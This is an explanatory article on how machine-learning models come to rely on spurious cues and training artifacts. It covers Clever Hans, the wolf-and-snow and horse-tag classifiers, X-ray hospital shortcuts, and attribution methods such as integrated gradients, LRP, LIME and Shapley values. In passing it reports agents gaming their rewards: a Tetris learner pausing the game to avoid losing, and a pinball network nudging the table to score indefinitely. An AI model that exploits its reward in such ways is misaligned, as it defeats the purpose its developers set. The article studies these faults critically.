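# Testing whether models rely on stable features, spurious cues or training artifacts

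## What it means for a model to rely on a stable or a spurious feature

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer learns from examples and uses to turn inputs into answers. For example, developers may give a training procedure many X-rays, each with a diagnosis, and the procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the diagnoses. They then test the model on held-out data, which are examples from the same collection that were not used in training. A high score shows that the model predicts well on inputs of that kind, but not which properties of the inputs its predictions depend on. One model may detect pneumonia from the lungs, while another relies on a tag that a particular hospital prints on its images, which predicts pneumonia because that hospital treats more of it. Both can get the same score, but the second will fail at a hospital with different tags.

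Researchers can test which kind of feature a model relies on in several ways. They score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, edit one property of the input and watch the output, withhold the evidence a task is supposed to need, test on data where a convenient cue no longer correlates with the answer, or examine the model's internal activity. Most of these methods change one cue, keep the rest the same, and check whether performance holds up, as a psychologist did with a horse before computers existed.

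### The horse that read its questioner

In the early 1900s, a German mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Oskar Pfungst took over the investigation and published his results in 1907.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes asking a horse, Hans, the same kind of question under two conditions that differed only in whether the questioner knew the answer. When an assistant held up number cards that nobody present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests, so he was relying on something that came from a person. Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With Hans in large blinders, the questioner set a problem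 from where the horse could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and repeated it. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. He wore the blinders in both sets, so their discomfort cannot explain the difference.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners leaned forward slightly after posing a problem, which made Hans start tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, which made him stop. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue on purpose. He asked the horse to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this sort came out the same way.

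An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly misled the investigation. Hans could see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests the observers could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted those 39 as tests without sight, and because Hans answered 72% of them correctly, he seemed not to need to see the questioner. A test that removes only part of a cue can fail to reveal that the subject depends on it completely.

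### Three questions about a cue

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model could use, such as a single pixel, a column of a table or snow in the background. A *stable feature* keeps its relation to the correct answer across the settings where people will use the model. A *spurious cue* is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A model follows a *shortcut* when it relies on such a cue instead of the features the task is about. For Hans, the cue was the jerk of the head, and the shortcut was to keep tapping until the head went up.

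*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls spurious cues world-induced if they come from the world and sampling-induced if they come from how the dataset was made. Water in the background is a world-induced cue for waterbirds, because they spend more time near water and a model can use the background instead of recognising the bird. A photographer's signature is a sampling-induced cue if it happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A *training artifact* is a spurious cue created by how people collected, labelled or processed the data, or by what the training rewarded. As an example of a faulty reward, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing.

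*Reliance*, finally, is a fact about the model. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its predictions.

We can now separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a cue correlates with the label in the data, whether the model uses the cue, and whether the correlation will last. Each needs different evidence, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 500 show illness, and a hospital tag appears on 450 of the ill and 50 of the healthy. A rule that uses only the tag, calling tagged images ill and untagged ones healthy, classifies 450 of each group correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. A rule based on the lungs scores 85%. A held-out test set from the same source has the same mix of tags, so the tag rule scores higher there too, and a developer choosing by test score would pick it. At a hospital where half the ill and half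 the healthy carry the tag, the tag rule falls to 50%, no better than chance, while the lung rule stays at 85%. At a hospital where the tag is as strongly associated with health as it was with illness in the original set, the tag rule would score 10%.

Counting tags in the dataset shows whether they correlate with the label, without a model. Learning whether a given model uses the tag requires an experiment on that model, such as adding the tag to an image without changing the lungs. Whether the correlation will last depends on how other hospitals print their tags, and neither the dataset nor the model contains that information. One answer doesn't determine the others, since a model may ignore a strong correlation in its data or use one that always holds.

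Geirhos and colleagues tested a small version of this example by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so the network's good performance on those didn't show which rule it used. When the researchers moved the objects around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

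*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same crossing of cue and task to a more elaborate system, a robot that acts on a verbal instruction and a camera image. In training, each instruction tends to appear with its own irrelevant visual cue. In the test, the instruction for task A appears with the cue for task B, so the robot attempts A if it follows the instruction and B if it relies on the cue. The paper reports the percentage of all test episodes in which the robot attempts the cue's task. This percentage is more informative about reliance on the cue than a failure rate, because a robot can also fail by dropping things.

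### Why training favours such cues

The usual way to train a model is to minimise its average error on the training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct label, n the number of examples and ℓ a penalty for getting the label wrong. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, observe that the optimisation takes no account of which attributes are spurious. Anything that lowers the average will do.

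In the hospital example, this is already enough to produce a shortcut. Suppose the tag rule and the lung rule make their mistakes independently within both the ill and the healthy groups. They disagree on 220 of the 1,000 images, and the tag rule is right on 135 of these and the lung rule on 85. A learner that has access to both and is trained only to maximize accuracy should follow the tag whenever they disagree, so reading the lungs would never change its diagnosis. This is the best rule available given its data and objective.

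However, neural networks favour some cues more than the statistics warrant. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who paired a handwritten digit with a photograph in each image. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained relied on the digit alone. Replacing the photograph with another did not change the prediction, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies reduced the reliance on the digit.

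When two cues predict the label equally well, a model can ignore one without losing accuracy on the training data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks would also ignore the more predictive cue. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. Their artificial data contained a core feature and a shortcut feature, and they varied each property independently, for example by amplifying the part of the input that carried the shortcut. To measure reliance, they gave a trained model 900 inputs covering all combinations of the two features and computed how closely its decisions followed the shortcut minus how closely they followed the core feature. They then subtracted the same quantity for a statistically optimal classifier,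 so the result measures how much more the model relies on the shortcut than the features' predictivity justifies.

The experiments found a substantial bias towards shortcut features. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, networks still leaned towards the shortcut once its signal was 64 times stronger. The bias grew with the number of layers, and purely linear models showed almost none. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, when the experimenters made the background a better predictor of the bird, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Removing or greying out the background recovered part of the loss.

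Hermann and colleagues also argue mathematically that the bias arises from nonlinearity itself. Their argument covers an idealised, very wide network with one hidden layer and uses several approximations, so it supports the experimental results but does not show that the same explanation holds for large modern networks.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied how a small two-layer network comes to rely on a spurious cue during ordinary training. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone helps predict it. The third entry is the spurious cue, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The paper proves that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently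 by the cue, little error remains to drive further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% where the cue matches the label and to zero where it doesn't, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the cue been absent. The proof requires λ to shrink as the lists get longer, so exceptions to the cue all but disappear. When λ is fixed, the paper offers preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, though it always retains the cue.

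Would more data help, then? Geirhos and colleagues doubted it, since very large datasets still contain systematic biases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more exact answer. They treat learning as compression. The learner picks the model with the smallest total

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A rule based on a simple cue has a small L. If it predicts less well than the robust rule, it also has a larger D, and the two totals meet at

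N* = (L_robust − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust).

The simple cue gives the shorter description when the number of training examples, N, is below N*, and the robust rule does above it. In experiments on handwritten digits with misleading colours, networks switched from colour to shape as N grew, as predicted. In a second experiment, the unreliable cue was a set of watermarks that were harder to learn than the digit shapes but more predictive, and more data made the networks switch from shape to the watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory assumes that candidate models use entirely separate features, whereas real networks blend features and switch gradually.

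The hospital tag is worse than either case. It is simpler than the lungs and more predictive, so the denominator in the formula is negative and no number of extra X-rays from the same source would favour reading the lungs alone. That would take different data, a different objective or, sometimes, a different architecture. For example, a convolutional network applies the same detector at every position in an image, so it could not have used the shortcut in the stars-and-moons experiment.

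### Data leakage

The tag will still be on the images when doctors use the model, even if its meaning has changed. *Data leakage* is a separate fault, in which training uses information that won't be available when the model makes real predictions. For example, a table for predicting late flights might include a column for minutes of delay, which predicts lateness perfectly but is empty when anyone needs the forecast. The term also covers mistakes in dividing the data, such as putting one X-ray of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, so that the model can score well on the test by recognising the patient.

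Leakage is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and identified eight types. They also reanalyzed studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, by a wide margin. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better. A test of reliance will flag a leaked column as readily as a spurious cue, because the model depends on both. Telling them apart requires checking whether the value exists before the prediction is made or only afterward.

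### Who decides that a cue is spurious

Whether a feature is relevant or spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort the photographs by habitat instead of by bird, the water behind the bird would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one, even though the images and the correlation would be the same. *Navigating Shortcuts* makes this point with its own running example, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

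Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide in practice whether a correlation is spurious. They read 287 papers and recorded why researchers objected to a correlation, allowing more than one reason per paper. The objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data in 44% of papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it does harm in 28%, and that a human would not use it in 18%. Researchers used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, in only 4%.

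A feature can be spurious on one of these grounds and stable on another. The height of the tide is correlated with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both. Statisticians call this correlation spurious, since changing the tide would not change how bright the night is. Yet the correlation holds month after month, and Bell and Wang remark that a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Moonlight is therefore a stable feature if the test is whether the relation persists where the model will be used.

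That criterion suits anyone who wants to know whether a model will keep working, but they have to name the settings they have in mind, because no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely name them. Suppose the hospital's tag marks the ward that takes the sickest patients. If the model is only used at that hospital, the tag carries information a doctor might want. If the hospital sells the model to a clinic with no such ward, the tag becomes a spurious cue, even though the model has not changed and every test of its reliance on the tag would give the same result.

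## Well-known cases and how each was exposed

Researchers have documented real cases similar to the invented hospital tag. Image classifiers recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the picture, X-ray models relied on which hospital an image came from, and a game-playing agent ran past the object it was supposed to collect. Many accounts of these cases add details that the original papers don't contain, so this section uses those papers to describe what each experiment did and found.

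A popular story that Geirhos and colleagues call the "tank legend" has no traced source. In the usual telling, an army trained a neural network to detect tanks in photographs. The network did well on held-out photographs but failed in the field because it had learned to distinguish the weather. The photographers had taken the tank pictures in one kind of weather and the others in another. The story illustrates the problem but is not evidence of it, because there is no dataset to check or experiment to repeat.

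### Photographs

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately built a wolf classifier that relied on snow, though people often describe this fault as an accident. They wanted to know whether people could spot a bad model if they saw an explanation of its predictions. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on them. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

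They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the model called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. Ten students trusted the model to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. The students then saw the same pictures with the regions that mattered most to each prediction according to LIME, a scoring method that the paper introduced. After seeing these, 3 students trusted the model and 25 mentioned the snow. The trial was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

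*LIMEtree* (2020) later questioned the explanation, which turned out to depend on the colour used to cover parts of the image. LIME had tested each region by covering it with its average colour, but snow covered this way still looks like snow. This casts doubt on the explanation that students saw, but not on the fault in the classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues had built in and then observed on the 60 photographs.

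The same 2016 paper also describes a fault that the researchers had not planted. They trained two versions of a classifier on a standard collection of online newsgroup posts, removing many of the words that would not generalise before training the second. The first version scored 94.0% on held-out posts and the second 88.6%, but on a separate dataset about religion the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have selected the version that generalised worse.

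The horse classifier's fault also came from ordinary data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the local patterns in an image. Both had excellent held-out accuracy on categories such as horses. The researchers then drew heatmaps of the parts of each picture that contributed most to the prediction. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

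Two edits confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures significantly weakened that classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The tag can't explain all of the classifier's success, because most horse pictures didn't have one. When the researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found that the classifier also used the horse and rider in some pictures, and wooden hurdles and other riding scenery in others. They also used this grouping to find a training artifact in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this padding as a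 sign of an aeroplane, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this cue when inspecting the heatmaps by eye.

The example of the cow outside its usual pasture rests on less evidence. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran three photographs through a commercial tagging service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and in a third picture, by the sea, it identified the animal only as "mammal". These pictures illustrate the problem, but three are too few to measure it, and they differ in more than the scenery.

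The paper's actual measurements come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The researchers trained a network to identify animals at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the rates fell to 8% and 20%. Removing most of the scenery therefore reduced errors at both sets of locations, but the rate at the new ones was still more than twice as high. A new location also brings a different camera, angle and lighting, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the network's poor generalisation was due to the background.

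In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture, which almost always go together in photographs. They first removed the texture by turning objects into silhouettes and outlines. Networks did much worse than people on these images, but the networks had never seen such drawings, so the unfamiliar style could have been the reason.

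The researchers made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They used only objects and textures that all four tested networks could recognise separately. People and networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%. Answers that matched neither were also common, because many of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike.

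The four networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where texture alone is often enough to identify the category. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, still included the right category in its top five predictions for 70% of held-out pictures. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. On the repainted pictures, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of the conflicts, so the original reliance on texture came largely from the data rather than the network's design.

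Texture is less clearly a spurious cue. An elephant's skin does help identify it, and the network trained on repainted pictures did worse on ordinary photographs, where its first guess was right 60% of the time, compared with 76% for the standard network. However, it did better on every kind of distorted image the researchers tried except blurred ones. Texture may therefore be stable enough for a model that will only be used on clean photographs, but not for one used on noisy images.

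### X-rays

Medical studies usually report a model's AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from the Indiana University network.

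Even without the Indiana data, the pooled score looked odd because it was higher than the network's score on either source alone. When the researchers tested the sources separately, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled score was probably higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so a model could improve its score a lot by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

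To test this explanation, the researchers varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the network trained on that group had an AUC of 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 but the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity when it helped predict pneumonia. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia.

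Besides their pneumonia model, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image, but it didn't need the token, because most regions of an image were enough to identify the source. People often retell this study as the story of a pneumonia model that relied on the token, and the survey by Geirhos and colleagues gives roughly this version. The result shows that a network can easily detect the hospital from an X-ray, but not that the pneumonia model used the token to do so.

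Using X-rays from only one hospital doesn't solve the problem. Another of their networks distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% among the emergency patients. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the resulting differences in the images only when they later reviewed them by hand.

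Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found this kind of reliance within a single hospital system. Their model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then matched each fracture image in the test set with an image of a similar patient without a fracture, so that the matched characteristics no longer helped to predict the answer.

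| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched by hospital variables, such as scanner, department and priority of the order | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. The smaller size of the new test sets can't explain the drop, because the randomly chosen set gave almost the original result. Balancing only age and sex would not have revealed anything wrong.

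Gale and colleagues had earlier built a fracture detector with an AUC of 0.99, and it kept that score under the same matching test, although fewer variables were available to match on. Their system cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and then analyzed it at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had used a simpler model that took shrunken images of the whole X-ray as input and was trained on only 572 images of fractures. Their result is strong evidence about that model, but it doesn't suggest that networks in general can't learn to detect fractures.

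Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data of this kind, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset in which the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain.

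The networks performed worse on the other dataset, whichever one they were trained on. DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but 0.70 and 0.76 on outside images, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Using simpler models didn't close the gap, and neither did counting only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of the disease.

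Heatmaps for a network that predicted COVID-19 highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half for the negative image, but fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the positive image, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

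The outside scores may also be too high, because the networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. When a spurious cue is also present at the second hospital, performance there can stay high, and an outside test alone will not reveal the problem.

Later work traced other cues to how people assembled the data. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported that differences in image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences.

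It is uncertain whether any of these models affected patients. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed one of them, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. A review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

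### Games

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward, and by default it is always at the right end. An agent that runs to the right end therefore earns the same reward in every training level as one that goes for the coin.

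In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels where the coin was always at the end, then placed the coin at random in the test levels. The agent still moved competently through the level, but it missed the coin and ran to the end. Unlike the image classifiers, the agent kept its skill but applied it to the wrong goal.

The researchers also trained agents on levels with different proportions of randomly placed coins. Agents that saw more of these levels were less likely to make this mistake. A different team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. They found that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level. The evidence is strong because moving the coin exposed the fault, varying the coin's position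 in training removed the fault, and a second team confirmed both results.

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case, a network that played Atari Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network nudged the virtual table to keep the ball rolling over a scoring switch, which earned points indefinitely. A real pinball machine would detect the movement and end the turn. The network had learned exactly what earned points in the game, so its strategy is a fault only if the purpose was to learn pinball as people play it.

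### How the cues came to light

Standard held-out accuracy revealed none of these faults because held-out data from the same source contain the same cues, as in the invented hospital tag example. Relying on the cue even raised the score for the newsgroup and pneumonia models.

Most of the faults were found through a second source of data or a deliberate change. A second source can reveal a fault even when nobody knows what to look for, but it doesn't identify the cue. A deliberate change, such as moving a coin or swapping a marker, identifies the cue, but only if someone already suspects it. Researchers used heatmaps to find the horse tag and the X-ray markers as suspects, then confirmed them with edits.

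These cases don't show how common shortcuts are, because researchers found them by looking where they had a second dataset or a reason for doubt. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists many more, including speaker recognition that relies on the microphone and intrusion detection that flags harmless traffic from rare addresses. The list gives no error rates, so it is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating how often models fail.

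## Scoring how much each input feature contributed

The heatmaps that led researchers to the horse tag and the X-ray markers came from attribution methods. An *attribution* gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. In a photograph the features are usually pixels, and a heatmap is a picture of their scores.

Let xᵢ be the value of feature i, f(x) the model's output for the whole input x (such as its score for "pneumonia"), and φᵢ the score a method gives feature i. Six common methods compute φᵢ in different ways, and each measures something different.

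| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | How fast would the output change if this feature changed very slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | As a blank input gradually turns into this one, how much of the change in output comes through this feature? |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | If we pass the output back through the network layer by layer, what share reaches this feature? |
| LIME | What weight does this feature get in a simple model that imitates the real one near this input? |
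| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose if we shuffle this feature's values among the examples? |
| Shapley values | How much does learning this feature's value change the expected output, on average? |

None of the six scores is an exact measure of reliance, and the reasons differ from method to method.

### Scores from inside the network

The input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂, which are the same for every input. A neural network's gradients vary from input to input, and a gradient can be zero even where the feature matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with a single feature, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At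 x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature the model uses.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline x′ to represent the absence of the features, such as a black image. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 points along the path. In the single-feature example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the difference between the outputs at x = 2 and x = 0. In general, the feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*.

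The scores depend on the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because the score includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black image as the baseline, the black letters on a hospital tag would score zero even if the network relied on them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the horse heatmaps, starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units below those, until it reaches the pixels. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, the relevance R of unit i is

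Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another. It passes 4 back to the first and 2 back to the second. As Lapuschkin and colleagues explain, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output f(x). The rule has several variants. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on how each network arrives at its output. Gradients and integrated gradients do not have this problem.

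### Scores from outputs alone

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies closer to the original, and λ keeps the weights small. The weight wᵢ is the score of feature i. For photographs, zᵢ is usually 1 if a region is visible and 0 if the software has covered it. The scores depend on which copies count as close and on what covers the regions, which is why the colour of the cover mattered for the wolves in snow.

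Permutation importance describes a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. Someone shuffles one feature among the examples, so that each X-ray gets the tag status of another X-ray at random, and measures how much the error rises:

importance of feature i = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, the rule that used only the hospital tag was right 90% of the time. Shuffling the tags among the X-rays breaks their link to illness, so the rule's accuracy falls to about 50%. This drop of about 40 percentage points is the tag's importance. The lungs have zero importance because the rule doesn't use them.

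At the second hospital, half the ill patients and half the healthy ones had the tag. Shuffling the tag there leaves the model's accuracy at about 50%, so the tag's importance score is zero, even though the model uses nothing else. But shuffling would change about half of the model's diagnoses, so counting changed diagnoses instead of errors would reveal the reliance on the tag at both hospitals.

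### Shapley values and missing features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the features are the players. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the expected output changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

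Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over all d! orders, S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the expected output given only the values of the features in S. The number of orders grows so quickly with d that software usually has to approximate the average, as the popular package SHAP does. Shapley values are also complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output and its average.

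Two complete methods can still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5. The output stays at 0 until both features have changed to their input values, so the second to change gets the credit, and Shapley values average over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

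Researchers have tried to settle such choices with axioms, formal properties that a method ought to have. Integrated gradients was originally claimed to be the only method with certain properties, but others found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reviews this history and proves that, within a class of methods, integrated gradients is the only one to satisfy each of four other sets of axioms. Such proofs help people who already know which properties they want, but don't establish that those properties help to detect a shortcut.

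For Shapley values, the most important choice is how to handle missing features. Most models can't run on an incomplete input, so computing v(S) means filling in the features outside S. One way is to draw their values from the whole dataset, independently of the features in S. The other is to draw them conditionally, using only values that occur together with those in S.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability one half, so the two features are always equal. The average output is 0.5 and the output for (1, 1) is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features.

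| Known features | Expected output, missing features drawn independently | Expected output, missing features drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, x₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never changes it, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. With conditional draws, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too. Whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and x₂ gets half the credit although the model never uses it.

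Suppose x₁ is a hospital tag and x₂ is a shadow on the lungs. A model that used only the tag would get equal conditional scores for the tag and the shadow, as if it relied on both. A model that used only the shadow would get the same scores, because the two models give the same output on every input in the data, and conditional draws never produce any other input. Independent draws also include (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only inputs on which the models' outputs differ.

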